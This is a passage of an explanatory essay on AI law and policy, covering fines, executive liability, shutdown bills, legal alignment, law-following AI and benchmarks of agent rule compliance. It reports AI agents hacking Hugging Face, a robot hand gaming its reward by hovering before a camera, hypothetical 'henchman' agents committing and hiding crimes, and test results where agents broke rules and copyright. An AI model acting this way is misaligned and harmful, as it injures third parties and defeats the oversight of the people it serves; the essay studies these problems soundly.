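People may also feel differently about paying a charge than about breaking a rule. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where staff sometimes had to stay behind because parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. Late collections rose and settled at about twice their earlier rate. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late.

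One explanation is that parents felt guilty about imposing on the teachers until the fine made lateness seem like a service they were buying. Another, from Gneezy and Rustichini, is that parents had not known what the centre would do about lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was mild.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about companies. It involved ten day-care centres, a tiny fine, and parents who met the teachers every day. A much larger fine would presumably have made the parents arrive on time. Companies already have lawyers who compare costs with penalties, so there may be less guilt for a fine to remove.

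The second explanation, that a fine changes what people expect from the authorities, carries over better and also fits the paper mills. If the Haifa parents had feared something worse, the fine would have reassured them, whereas the mills may have expected no penalty at all. Facebook's shares rose in July 2019 on news that the Federal Trade Commission would fine the company $5 billion over privacy, even though the fine was the largest of its kind. Many investors had probably expected harsher restrictions on its business.

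Whether a penalty is seen as a fee or as punishment for wrongdoing may matter most to an AI company's employees. An engineer might refuse to help break the law but go along if the company treats the penalty as a fee it has budgeted for. Legislatures can support that reluctance by avoiding fines that look like fees and by adding non-financial penalties.

### Prison and personal liability

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders. A manager who owns 0.01% of a developer bears $10,000 of a $100 million fine and may gain far more from an early launch. Personal liability removes this mismatch by penalizing the manager directly, and a manager cannot pass a prison sentence on to an employer.

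The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that reports of the break-in at Hugging Face would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) explains that, under the federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not look to the current law for such a charge.

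The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees about later incidents. He told CyberScoop that the first company whose agents did this could claim ignorance, but that nobody can after it has happened several times. Even the first company's claim may be open to dispute. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked OpenAI's agents to an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has said it is investigating. If the agents were responsible, whether the company can claim ignorance depends on when its staff learned of the earlier attack.

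Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make liability easier to establish. As MeriTalk describes it, a business that knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and the developer failed to install reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block offenders.

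A "reason to know" standard would make ignorance less useful to developers, because they could no longer defend themselves by saying they had never tested for a danger that others in the industry had found. But the standard is unusually low for a crime, and it would let prosecutors punish carelessness, which the law usually leaves to civil suits. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that participants in a congressional panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

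Murphy said that the bill would make heads of large AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". Whether an executive went to prison would depend on what a prosecutor could show about them. A chief executive may know little about a particular model, while the head of safety has read every test report and is the easiest person to convict. Careful people might then avoid the safety job. American food law addresses this problem by holding executives liable for violations they had the authority to prevent, whether or not they caused them. On this basis, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse in *United States v. Park* (1975). His fines came to $250, and a court would surely be more cautious about applying such a rule to an offence that carries years in prison.

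Florida's attorney general has filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman personally, seeking an order that would stop the company from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act. The bill would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

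### Forbidding a release

A company facing only a money penalty can choose to go ahead and pay. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, explained when the law should take that choice away. A liability rule lets someone take what belongs to another if they pay a price set by a court, while a property rule requires the owner's consent. For example, a driver who dents a car must pay for the repair, but nobody may take the car without the owner's consent, even by paying its market value.

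Making companies pay for the harm they cause works well when a court can value the loss and collect the money, and when asking permission in advance would be impractical. A possible catastrophe meets only the last condition. Nobody could ask everyone at risk for consent, and no developer could pay for the worst outcomes. Several proposals in Washington would therefore have officials refuse permission on the public's behalf.

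| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Senate draft (September 2026) | Anthropic's draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by order | The federal government, to an extent still under discussion | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a judge would consider the danger | After the model has stopped | If the company challenges the decision | Before the model stops |
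| What would justify it | An imminent risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A judgement that the model is unsafe | An imminent risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relies on Reuters' reporting for her account of the Senate draft because the negotiators had published no text. The draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks.

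Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order stopping a model's development, internal use or sale. The order could rest on a preliminary judgement, and the company need not be warned if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, which the department itself would hold. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and be renewable on fresh findings. Apart from constitutional claims, a court could review the matter only after the final order, and the model would stay stopped in the meantime unless the judge decided otherwise.

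Under the bill, breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. A developer whose model earned more than about $3.65 billion a year would still come out ahead after paying the maximum fine. The bill also provides for court injunctions and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, which make the order a real prohibition.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a model would keep running until the department had persuaded a judge to suspend it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other federal agency or officer could suspend the model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the arrangement as a guard against abuse and compared it with emergency orders in workplace safety. He added that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand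 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government has to be able to stop a model before arguing the case, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

Whether the Secretary should be able to stop a model before a judge rules depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose that stopping a model for a week costs the developer and its customers $100 million, and that the feared disaster would do $5 billion of damage. If a judge needs a week to decide, stopping the model first is better whenever the chance of disaster during that week exceeds 2%. For a disaster of $500 billion, the threshold falls to 0.02%. The choice would matter much less if a judge could grant a temporary order within hours, but only if the law let the judge act on evidence as thin as the Secretary's.

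The argument for involving a judge rests on distrust of the executive. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But in remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he concedes that a president who disliked a company could abuse the power to shut down its models. Anthropic has reason to take this risk seriously, because the Pentagon banned it in February 2026. In June, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls also halted access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. The June episode shows that the government can already stop a model without a procedure designed for that purpose. The FRONTIER Act would at least require officials to give written reasons.

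The thresholds drew as much criticism as the procedure. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that Anthropic's draft would leave out AI-powered fraud and any danger to only a few people. Cimino said that the company took the figures from California law and that it is probably time to revisit them. Smaller harms would still be subject to lawsuits and fines, which suit such harms better because courts can put a value on the damage and most developers can pay for it. The word "imminent" may be a stricter limit than the thresholds. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen is dangerous from the day of its release, but officials may be unable to show that anyone is about to use it that way.

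An order also works only if the company can carry it out. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would require developers to build the technical means to shut down or slow their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Nobody can recall an open model once it is published, so the government would have to act before then, when most of the evidence of danger comes from the developer's own tests.

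## Can law state what a society values?

The bills in Congress offer developers little help in deciding how a model should behave while it runs. Neither an order to stop a dangerous model nor a duty to guard against catastrophe settles which hotel an AI assistant should book, or whether it should help a user tell a cruel lie. Several legal scholars and computer scientists think developers should look for answers in the rest of the law when they build AI systems. They treat statutes, contracts and court decisions as a record of what people in a society expect of each other.

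### Gaps in contracts and in instructions

Nobody can write down in advance everything they want a machine to do. Boeglin's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) gives the example of a robot that moves boxes across an office with a vase in the middle of the floor. Nobody has told the robot about the vase. Suppose its designer gives it one point per box, a trip straight across takes 10 seconds, and going round the vase takes 15. The robot can score up to 360 points an hour by driving through the vase and 240 by going round, so it learns to drive through. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but will then need one for breaking laptops, another for hitting sleeping dogs, and so on.

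*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball while human evaluators judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward. The mistake is easy to correct afterwards, but experienced researchers had not foreseen it, even in a tightly controlled setting.

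People who hire other people face the same difficulty. A contract with a removal firm probably won't mention the vase either. Economists call such a contract incomplete, because it leaves out some situations that may arise. Yet a removal worker paid by the box would still walk around the vase. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose proposal for private AI regulators came up earlier, drew this comparison in 2018. The worker's contract is no more complete than the robot's points, but he works "in an environment filled with rules and institutions". He knows that people think it wrong to smash a customer's belongings, and a court would read a duty of reasonable care into his contract.

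Courts and legislatures fill many other gaps. If a buyer and a seller of goods agree on everything except the price, the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of default rules for American trade, makes it a reasonable price at the time of delivery. If a term has two possible meanings, judges often choose the one that is worse for whoever wrote it. Shareholders can't list every decision they want a director to make, so company law makes directors fiduciaries, people who must put someone else's interests before their own. In each case the law turns a vague aim into a judgement about a particular situation, which is what the robot's designer needed.

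Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that researchers should try to build AI that can connect an incomplete agreement to the culture and law around it, as people do. Nay took the comparison in a more practical direction, arguing that AI could learn from lawyers' documents because they already contain much of what the removal worker knows.

### Statutes and cases as data

Nay thinks any guide to AI behaviour should meet three conditions. It should include a worked-out method for finding out what people value, combining their views and revising the result. It should become more useful as AI improves. And people should already have tested it in practice, preferably with records a machine can learn from. He argues that only law meets all three, because legislators, judges and lawyers have spent centuries writing general instructions, applying them to cases nobody foresaw and then amending them.

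He divides the material in two. An AI system learns what it should not do to the rest of society from public law, such as statutes and regulations, and how to serve its user from contracts and fiduciary duties. Fiduciary duty interests him most because it applies where one side knows much more than the other, as an investment adviser does and a capable AI system might. An investor cannot check every trade, so the law requires the adviser to be loyal as well as to follow instructions.

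Nay expects AI to learn most from standards, such as "drive reasonably", because a rule such as "do not exceed 60 miles an hour" fails when a driver has to get a dying passenger to hospital. Even simple rules are hard to put into code. In an experiment he cites, 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce ordinary speed limits, and their programs issued noticeably different numbers and types of tickets from the same driving data. Standards are easy for people to write but hard to follow, because nobody can be sure beforehand what a court will call reasonable. Nay thinks AI would need a lot of data to learn a standard, but could then apply it easily in new situations.

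Nay's main argument for law over other sources of values is legitimacy. A small group of people builds AI, and billions of others live with the results. Developers could follow their own beliefs, survey the public or pay people to label situations as right or wrong, but Nay objects that none of these methods has an accepted way to combine conflicting answers. Suppose a survey finds that 55% of people think an employer may read its staff's messages and 45% strongly disagree. The result doesn't show whether the strength of the minority's feeling should count, or what to do about messages to a doctor. Legislatures have a procedure for deciding the general question, and courts can then decide hard cases like the doctor's messages.

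This argument is good on authority but weaker on accuracy, because the survey could better measure what people currently think, especially if the statute is 40 years old. Nay accepts that law partly reflects who has held power and does not perfectly combine citizens' preferences. He claims only that it is the most legitimate source available. He also wants law to be made only by people, because law written by machines would no longer be evidence of human values.

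Boeglin adds that lawyers agree about what is legal much more than people agree about what is ethical, which makes a machine's legal answers easier to grade than its ethical ones. He notes that American appeals courts uphold more than 90% of trial court decisions. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions. But law also has millions of decided cases, which no body of ethical theory has.

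### Content, methods and institutions

By 2026 this idea had grown into a research programme called legal alignment, which uses law to decide how AI systems should behave. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, divide it into three uses of law:

- **Content.** AI systems would follow the rules that would bind a person doing the same thing. An AI agent building a website would check the licence on a photograph before copying it.
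- **Methods.** AI systems would interpret unclear instructions as lawyers interpret unclear statutes. Suppose a company tells its AI system to "respect privacy", and a user asks the system to find out who runs an anonymous account. The system would look at how people had resolved similar cases and at what the instruction was for.
- **Institutions.** Developers would copy legal arrangements that let people trust each other. An assistant with access to a bank account would act only within the authority its user had given it, as a human agent must, and would disclose conflicts of interest.

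Developers already borrow from law to some extent. Kolt and colleagues note that the first version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document setting out how the model should behave, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, requires its models to comply with applicable laws. But company staff write these documents with little public involvement and choose which legal texts to include.

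Boeglin, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks most writers on AI have treated law as a way to identify violations, when it could also guide how AI systems behave. He uses the example of a user who tells ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The highest-rated hotel with an available room charges $1,000, while an equally good one in neighbouring Indianapolis costs far less. The table shows how he would use existing law to guide the assistant.

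| Question for the assistant | Area of law | Result in the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| How much may it decide alone? | An agent's authority, and the duties of obedience and loyalty | It doesn't book without authorisation |
| Whose interests come first? | Rules on when one person becomes another's agent | It doesn't choose a worse hotel because its developer earns a higher commission |
| What does the user mean? | Interpretation of contracts and instructions | It considers the user's past bookings and ordinary commercial practice |
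| What is off limits whatever the user wants? | Criminal, constitutional and administrative law | It doesn't blackmail the hotelier or hack the booking system to get a lower rate |

Agency law also gives a fairly clear answer about the $1,000 room. An agent who should realise that an instruction has two possible meanings ordinarily has to ask before acting, so the assistant should find out whether the user is going to the race.

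Boeglin applies the same approach to the Character.AI case. A human fiduciary talking to Sewell Setzer would probably have had to notice that the boy was not in a state to judge his own interests, and stop playing along with his belief that he could join the character by dying. No court has held that a chatbot owes its users this duty, but Boeglin argues that a developer could train a system to meet it without waiting for a court or a legislature.

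### Cruelty that the law permits

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help him convince his elderly father, falsely, that the father's old friends stopped calling because they never liked him. The lie takes no money, so it is not fraud, and it damages nobody's reputation with a third person, so it is not defamation. American courts allow people to sue over deliberately caused distress only when the conduct is extreme, and one private lie would rarely qualify. Boeglin's own example is hate speech, which American law generally permits.

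Boeglin suggests that when the law gives no answer, an AI system could look for a principle behind the rules. For example, it could reason that a society which punishes fraud probably disapproves of lying to hurt people. It could also switch to another ethical theory, though none has general support, or leave the decision to the person it works for. Boeglin thinks gaps in the law are tolerable mainly because AI systems will nearly always be working for someone. That does little to help the father, because the assistant works for the person who wants to tell the lie.

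Looking for the principle behind a law gives a better answer in this case, but it is risky as a general method. Legislators often limit prohibitions on purpose. They may think a lie is wrong and also think that policing family conversations would be worse. An AI system that extended every prohibition to all the cases its principle covers would enforce rules that legislators chose not to make.

Agency law leaves room for conscience. A lawyer may generally withdraw if a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant, and an assistant could likewise refuse to help with the lie. But the rule on withdrawal doesn't specify what a lawyer should find repugnant.

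So law cannot fully state what a society values, and Kolt and colleagues don't claim that it can. They call legal alignment a "lower bound", meaning that an AI system should at least do nothing that would be illegal for a person, and that developers will need other sources for the rest. The cruel lie is not a counterexample to this more modest claim, because a minimum can be incomplete. The claim still faces other objections, because a minimum is useful only if it forbids the right things.

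### Who writes the law

Companies, including AI companies, spend money to shape the law, as OpenAI did when it lobbied over SB 53. If developers also trained their models to treat the law as a statement of public values, a company could help write a rule and then present its model's obedience to that rule as respect for democracy. Kolt and colleagues add that AI systems have begun to help draft and interpret legislation, so systems meant to follow the law may come to influence it. Nay himself wrote a 2023 paper about language models as corporate lobbyists.

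Boeglin replies that if the law is unfair, the remedy is to reform it for everyone. He sees no reason to hold AI to different rules from the ones people impose on themselves, and thinks any rival set would have a weaker claim to public consent. This is a persuasive argument against letting developers substitute their own values, because a company has far more control over its own documents than over Congress. But it doesn't show that a rule won by lobbying expresses what the public wants.

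The objection is weaker against law as a minimum standard. Lobbying over AI is mostly about who pays for harm, who may stop a model and what companies must disclose. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supports would limit a developer's liability for 100 deaths, but it would not make killing lawful. The prohibitions that matter most for an AI system's conduct, such as those on killing, theft and fraud, are much older than the AI industry and bind everyone.

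Ordinary laws can be unfair. Kolt and colleagues ask whether an AI system should uphold a tax law that mainly hurts a minority without enough votes to change it. Officials and citizens sometimes soften such a law by applying it loosely. If millions of copies of an AI model applied it exactly, it could be more unfair than the legislators who passed it expected.

### Different countries and new events

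Suppose an American company runs an assistant on servers in Ireland, and a user in Germany asks it to write a post denying the Holocaust. The post would be a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States. Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law might apply, including where the developer, the servers, the user and the people affected are located. Lawyers have long had rules for choosing between legal systems, and a developer could use the assistant's location data to apply them.

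Boeglin regards the differences as an advantage. Some governments are already developing their own AI because they doubt that American systems will reflect their values, and law gives developers a way to adapt one model to many places. But he admits that some countries' laws discriminate by race, religion or sex. A developer might try to avoid choosing between laws by obeying the strictest one involved. That would work for the Holocaust post, but it would also let a government that bans criticism of its president silence an assistant's users in other countries.

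Law also lags behind events, though courts can sometimes close the gap without new legislation. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios had missed weather warnings and lost their tows in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible under the existing standard of reasonable care, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

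But a court can do this only after someone has suffered harm and sued. Kolt and colleagues also point out that legislators wrote most laws with human limits in mind. One person asking a town hall for its records is harmless, but a million AI agents asking at once could bring its work to a halt. Legislators also expected the police to enforce traffic law only some of the time, so a self-driving car that never broke the speed limit, even on the way to hospital, would apply the law more strictly than they intended.

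Old law can work better as a guide for AI systems than as a basis for lawsuits. The federal hacking law, for example, is hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face because it requires intent. Kolt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking what the law would require if the system were human, whether or not the law actually applies to it. A person who knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission would break the hacking law, so an agent built to this standard should have stayed out. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a similar test. The risks they cover include a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

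### Unjust laws

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which Congress passed by the normal procedure, required American citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery and punished anyone who hid them. Kolt and colleagues say that a properly designed AI system must refuse to carry out laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination, so even a minimum standard based on law needs an exception.

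They are uneasy about how far the exception should go. An AI system that picked which laws to follow could undermine the principle that the law applies equally to everyone, and its judgement might be wrong. They mention international human rights law as a possible test for national laws. The Fugitive Slave Act would have failed that test, but human rights treaties are written in general terms and governments disagree about what they require.

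The exception is easier to defend if it covers only refusing to act. Most laws tell people what they may not do, so an assistant will seldom break one by declining to take part. If it refuses by mistake, somebody loses a service that a person could still provide. An AI system that secretly breaks the law for what it takes to be a good cause could do much more damage when it is wrong. The drawback is that, under the 1850 Act, an assistant limited to refusing would not help the slave catchers but would not hide the fugitive either. Kolt and colleagues accept that breaking the law is sometimes right, as in some acts of civil disobedience, and that a society whose AI systems never resisted a law could have new problems.

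### The letter and the purpose

A system could also follow the words of every law while defeating their purpose, much as the robot hand earned its reward without grasping the ball. A clever system might find loopholes faster than legislators could close them. The second use of law, its methods of interpretation, matters most in answering this objection. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a sheriff had arrested a mail carrier for murder, and prosecutors charged the sheriff under a statute against obstructing the mail. The Supreme Court refused to read the statute that literally because Congress could not have meant to protect a mail carrier from arrest for murder.

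Judges disagree about how far to go beyond the text of a law, so developers who borrowed their methods for an AI system would have to choose a school of interpretation, and that choice could change the result. The methods would still rule out readings that almost every judge would reject, including many of the crudest loopholes.

Much depends on what the AI system learns to count as law. Nay follows Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge who described law as a prediction of what courts will actually do, and he counts enforcement as useful data. In response to the complaint that nobody can obey hundreds of thousands of provisions, Boeglin suggests that an AI system could concentrate on laws that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce. Both suggestions are practical, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that law records what a society values. A system trained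 to predict penalties would learn that it can ignore a law once the agency enforcing it loses its budget, and it might treat a fine as a price, as some companies do.

Kolt and colleagues discuss an alternative based on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between people who obey a rule only to avoid punishment and people who accept it as a reason for acting. They suggest building AI systems that treat law as a reason for acting. The $1 million cap on fines under SB 53 would be irrelevant to such a system, because the prohibition itself would be its reason to comply. The idea of law as a minimum needs this approach, because otherwise the minimum falls wherever enforcement is weak.

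### What lies above the minimum

The argument that holds up is therefore narrower than the claim that law states what a society values. An AI system should refuse to do what would be illegal for a person, interpret laws according to their purpose, whether or not anyone enforces them, and decline to help carry out gravely unjust ones. Managers already have similar duties under company law. Directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, but a legal, profitable decision isn't necessarily a good one.

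Nay calls law the core of his approach but accepts that developers will need ethics where the law is silent or prejudiced. Boeglin thinks a legal minimum would free developers to concentrate on the questions the law leaves open, such as whether a model should write lawful hate speech. The argument from legitimacy helps least with these questions, because no legislature has decided them. For now a few companies decide them, in documents such as the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers to have a right to see the versions the companies actually use, with trade secrets removed, and point to early experiments in which members of the public deliberate about what the rules should be.

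## Can AI systems be made to obey the law?

A legal minimum protects people only if AI systems follow it even when their owners don't want them to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents to serve their owners loyally but refuse to do anything seriously illegal, even when directly ordered to.

### Loyal within the law

They contrast such an agent with what they call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its owner. A drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because he could lose the shipment in a traffic stop. A henchman would likewise avoid crimes that the police were likely to trace, but it would commit the others.

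An AI henchman would also have advantages over a human accomplice. Prosecutors couldn't offer it a plea bargain, its owner could erase its memory, and it could hide its crimes from the owner, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to want AI agents that will break the law for them. Most customers would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously hurt someone, but many might not mind if it broke a few minor laws to help them. A developer that sold only law-abiding agents would lose those customers to a less scrupulous rival, so the market alone won't produce law-following AI. A rule that bound every developer would remove this disadvantage.

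They care most about agents obeying the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and do not want agents to obey every law perfectly. They think the case is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials.

### Why not punish the owner afterwards?

In one example, a prison warden wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner. He forges a doctor's note, the pharmacist withholds the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf, even if the state itself is immune from a direct suit.

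Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The prisoner has nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a "person" under the statute, the pharmacist was deceived, and the state is still immune.

Human officials also restrain their superiors by refusing orders. A leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and any of them may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. In another example, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election opponent. Soldiers would have a duty to disobey, but agents built only for loyalty would hack the opponent's campaign bus and drive it off a bridge.

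Outside government, liability has its usual weaknesses. Victims may not detect the crime or be able to prove who caused it, and the company may be unable to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep lawsuits and fines but wouldn't depend on them where a lawless agent could do the most damage. In those settings, anyone who wanted to use an agent would first have to show through tests that it reliably follows the law. They compare this with how states treat companies. A state grants a corporate charter only for lawful purposes, forbids directors from knowingly breaking the law, and can ask a court to dissolve a company that keeps breaking it.

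They haven't decided whether private businesses should face the same requirement, which could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. One milder option is to make developers disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how well the agents do in tests. Another is to let people cancel any contract that an AI agent tricked them into, so that the agent's owner gains nothing from the trick.

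### Duties for something that is not a person

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the AI agent itself, as a "legal actor" that has duties but doesn't need rights. The law already separates the two for young children, who have many rights and few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that after a stabbing we should blame the stabber, not the knife. But they argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

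Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a partial precedent for giving AI agents legal duties in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that lack full legal personality. But fining or imprisoning an agent would achieve little. In practice, the agent's duty would be a standard that its developer had to build it to meet, and people would be held responsible for building or using an agent that didn't meet it.

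Many offences also require a particular state of mind. Fraud, for example, normally requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. Courts could infer an AI agent's intent from its instructions and training, much as juries infer a person's intent from circumstances. They could also read the reasoning that many models write out before acting, though this doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person.

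O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may not need to settle whether AI agents have intentions. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain someone's property cannot break a law against fraud, whatever goes on inside it. But an agent would break a rule against all such statements even if it only repeated a wrong price from a supplier's catalogue. They would therefore ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm.

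### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, place the duties entirely on people. They assume that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and worry that a company could use a program to escape any law that depends on intent. They propose that courts presume a program intends the foreseeable results of what it does. Where the law requires a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

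Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. An American politician who sues a newspaper must prove that it knew its story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Courts set this high bar so that the fear of lawsuits doesn't silence people. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program doesn't need this protection because it doesn't fear lawsuits. They think that when a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator, its designer should be liable if reasonable testing or filtering would have prevented it.

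A weakness of this argument is that the chatbot's developer can fear lawsuits even if the chatbot can't. A developer that expected politicians to sue might train its model to refuse all questions about them, including those it would answer correctly. As with questions about doses of medicine, a standard of reasonable care reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

Ayres and Balkin disagree with O'Keefe and colleagues about whether an agent can have duties, but under both proposals people end up paying. A developer's incentives depend on whether releasing a badly behaved agent costs it money, and under existing negligence law it often doesn't.

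### The remedial black hole

Suppose a small online shop tells an AI sales agent to keep the business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding people. If a human salesman had lied, his victims could sue him for deceit and sue the shop as his employer. But the AI agent is not a person and cannot commit a tort, so the shop may not be liable for its actions in the same way. The shop and the developer may not be directly liable for deceit either, because neither told a lie. A customer may still have a claim against the shop under their contract, but a victim who has no contract with the shop may have no claim against anyone.

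Ramakrishnan calls this the remedial black hole. Negligence law usually provides no remedy, because it rarely covers purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had carelessly prepared a false report on a client, and a company that relied on the report lost money it lent to the client. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for mere negligence. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts to say clever things about the market. Someone who loses money on the parrot's tips can't sue the trader, and there is no reason in existing doctrine to treat the developer of a fraudulent agent differently.

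The same gap exists for emotional harm. Negligence law generally covers severe distress only in narrow situations, such as seeing a close relative killed. A child traumatised by a chatbot's sexual messages might have no claim.

Ramakrishnan limits his proposed duty of care to AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. A general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress would be too broad, because it could expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit when a former pupil commits online fraud, or a developer when it retires a chatbot that users have grown attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

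He argues that judges could adopt it without new legislation. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated them less because of those promises. Courts have also created new torts before when the law fell behind ordinary moral opinion, as they did for invasions of privacy.

Ramakrishnan's duty could have a large effect on incentives. Suppose a developer's agents will defraud strangers of $20 million, and $1 million of testing and retraining would prevent most of the fraud. If nobody can sue, the developer saves $1 million by doing nothing. Under the duty, it would owe nothing if it did the work, but if it was careless, it would have to pay whenever victims won in court. The work would then be worth its cost if victims recovered more than a twentieth of their losses.

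SB 53 already uses a similar comparison with human crimes in its definition of catastrophic risk, which avoids questions about the model's mental state. But it applies the test only to disasters, and it requires developers to plan for them without giving victims a right to sue. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would go further than Ramakrishnan. It would make some developers strictly liable for certain injuries to outsiders when their model's conduct would have been negligent, tortious or criminal in a human.

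### How agents behave in tests

Researchers have begun to measure whether agents break rules while doing ordinary work. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes a test called MAC-Bench, which splits regulations into small rules and checks every step an agent takes with its tools. The table compares how often agents completed their tasks with how well they followed the rules.

| Model | Task success | Rule compliance |
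|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% |
| Claude 3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 93.7% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B (larger) | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B (smaller) | 85.3% | 18.2% |

The newer model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google completed more tasks than the older one but complied less. This fits the idea that developers reward their models for finishing tasks regardless of the rules. But the two Llama models did worst on both measures, and the larger one beat the smaller on both, so ability doesn't always come at the expense of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

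*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents on commercial jobs such as building a website, designing merchandise and preparing an investor pitch. Each job offered both public-domain images and copyrighted ones that the agents had no right to use. Agents chose copyrighted images despite the legal alternatives. Open-weight models broke the law more often when the researchers simulated certain user preferences or time pressure.

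*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents would break EU law in response to harmless requests. Scaling up the model did not make its choices more lawful. The test covered only single steps, so it could not detect an agent that broke the law through a series of actions.

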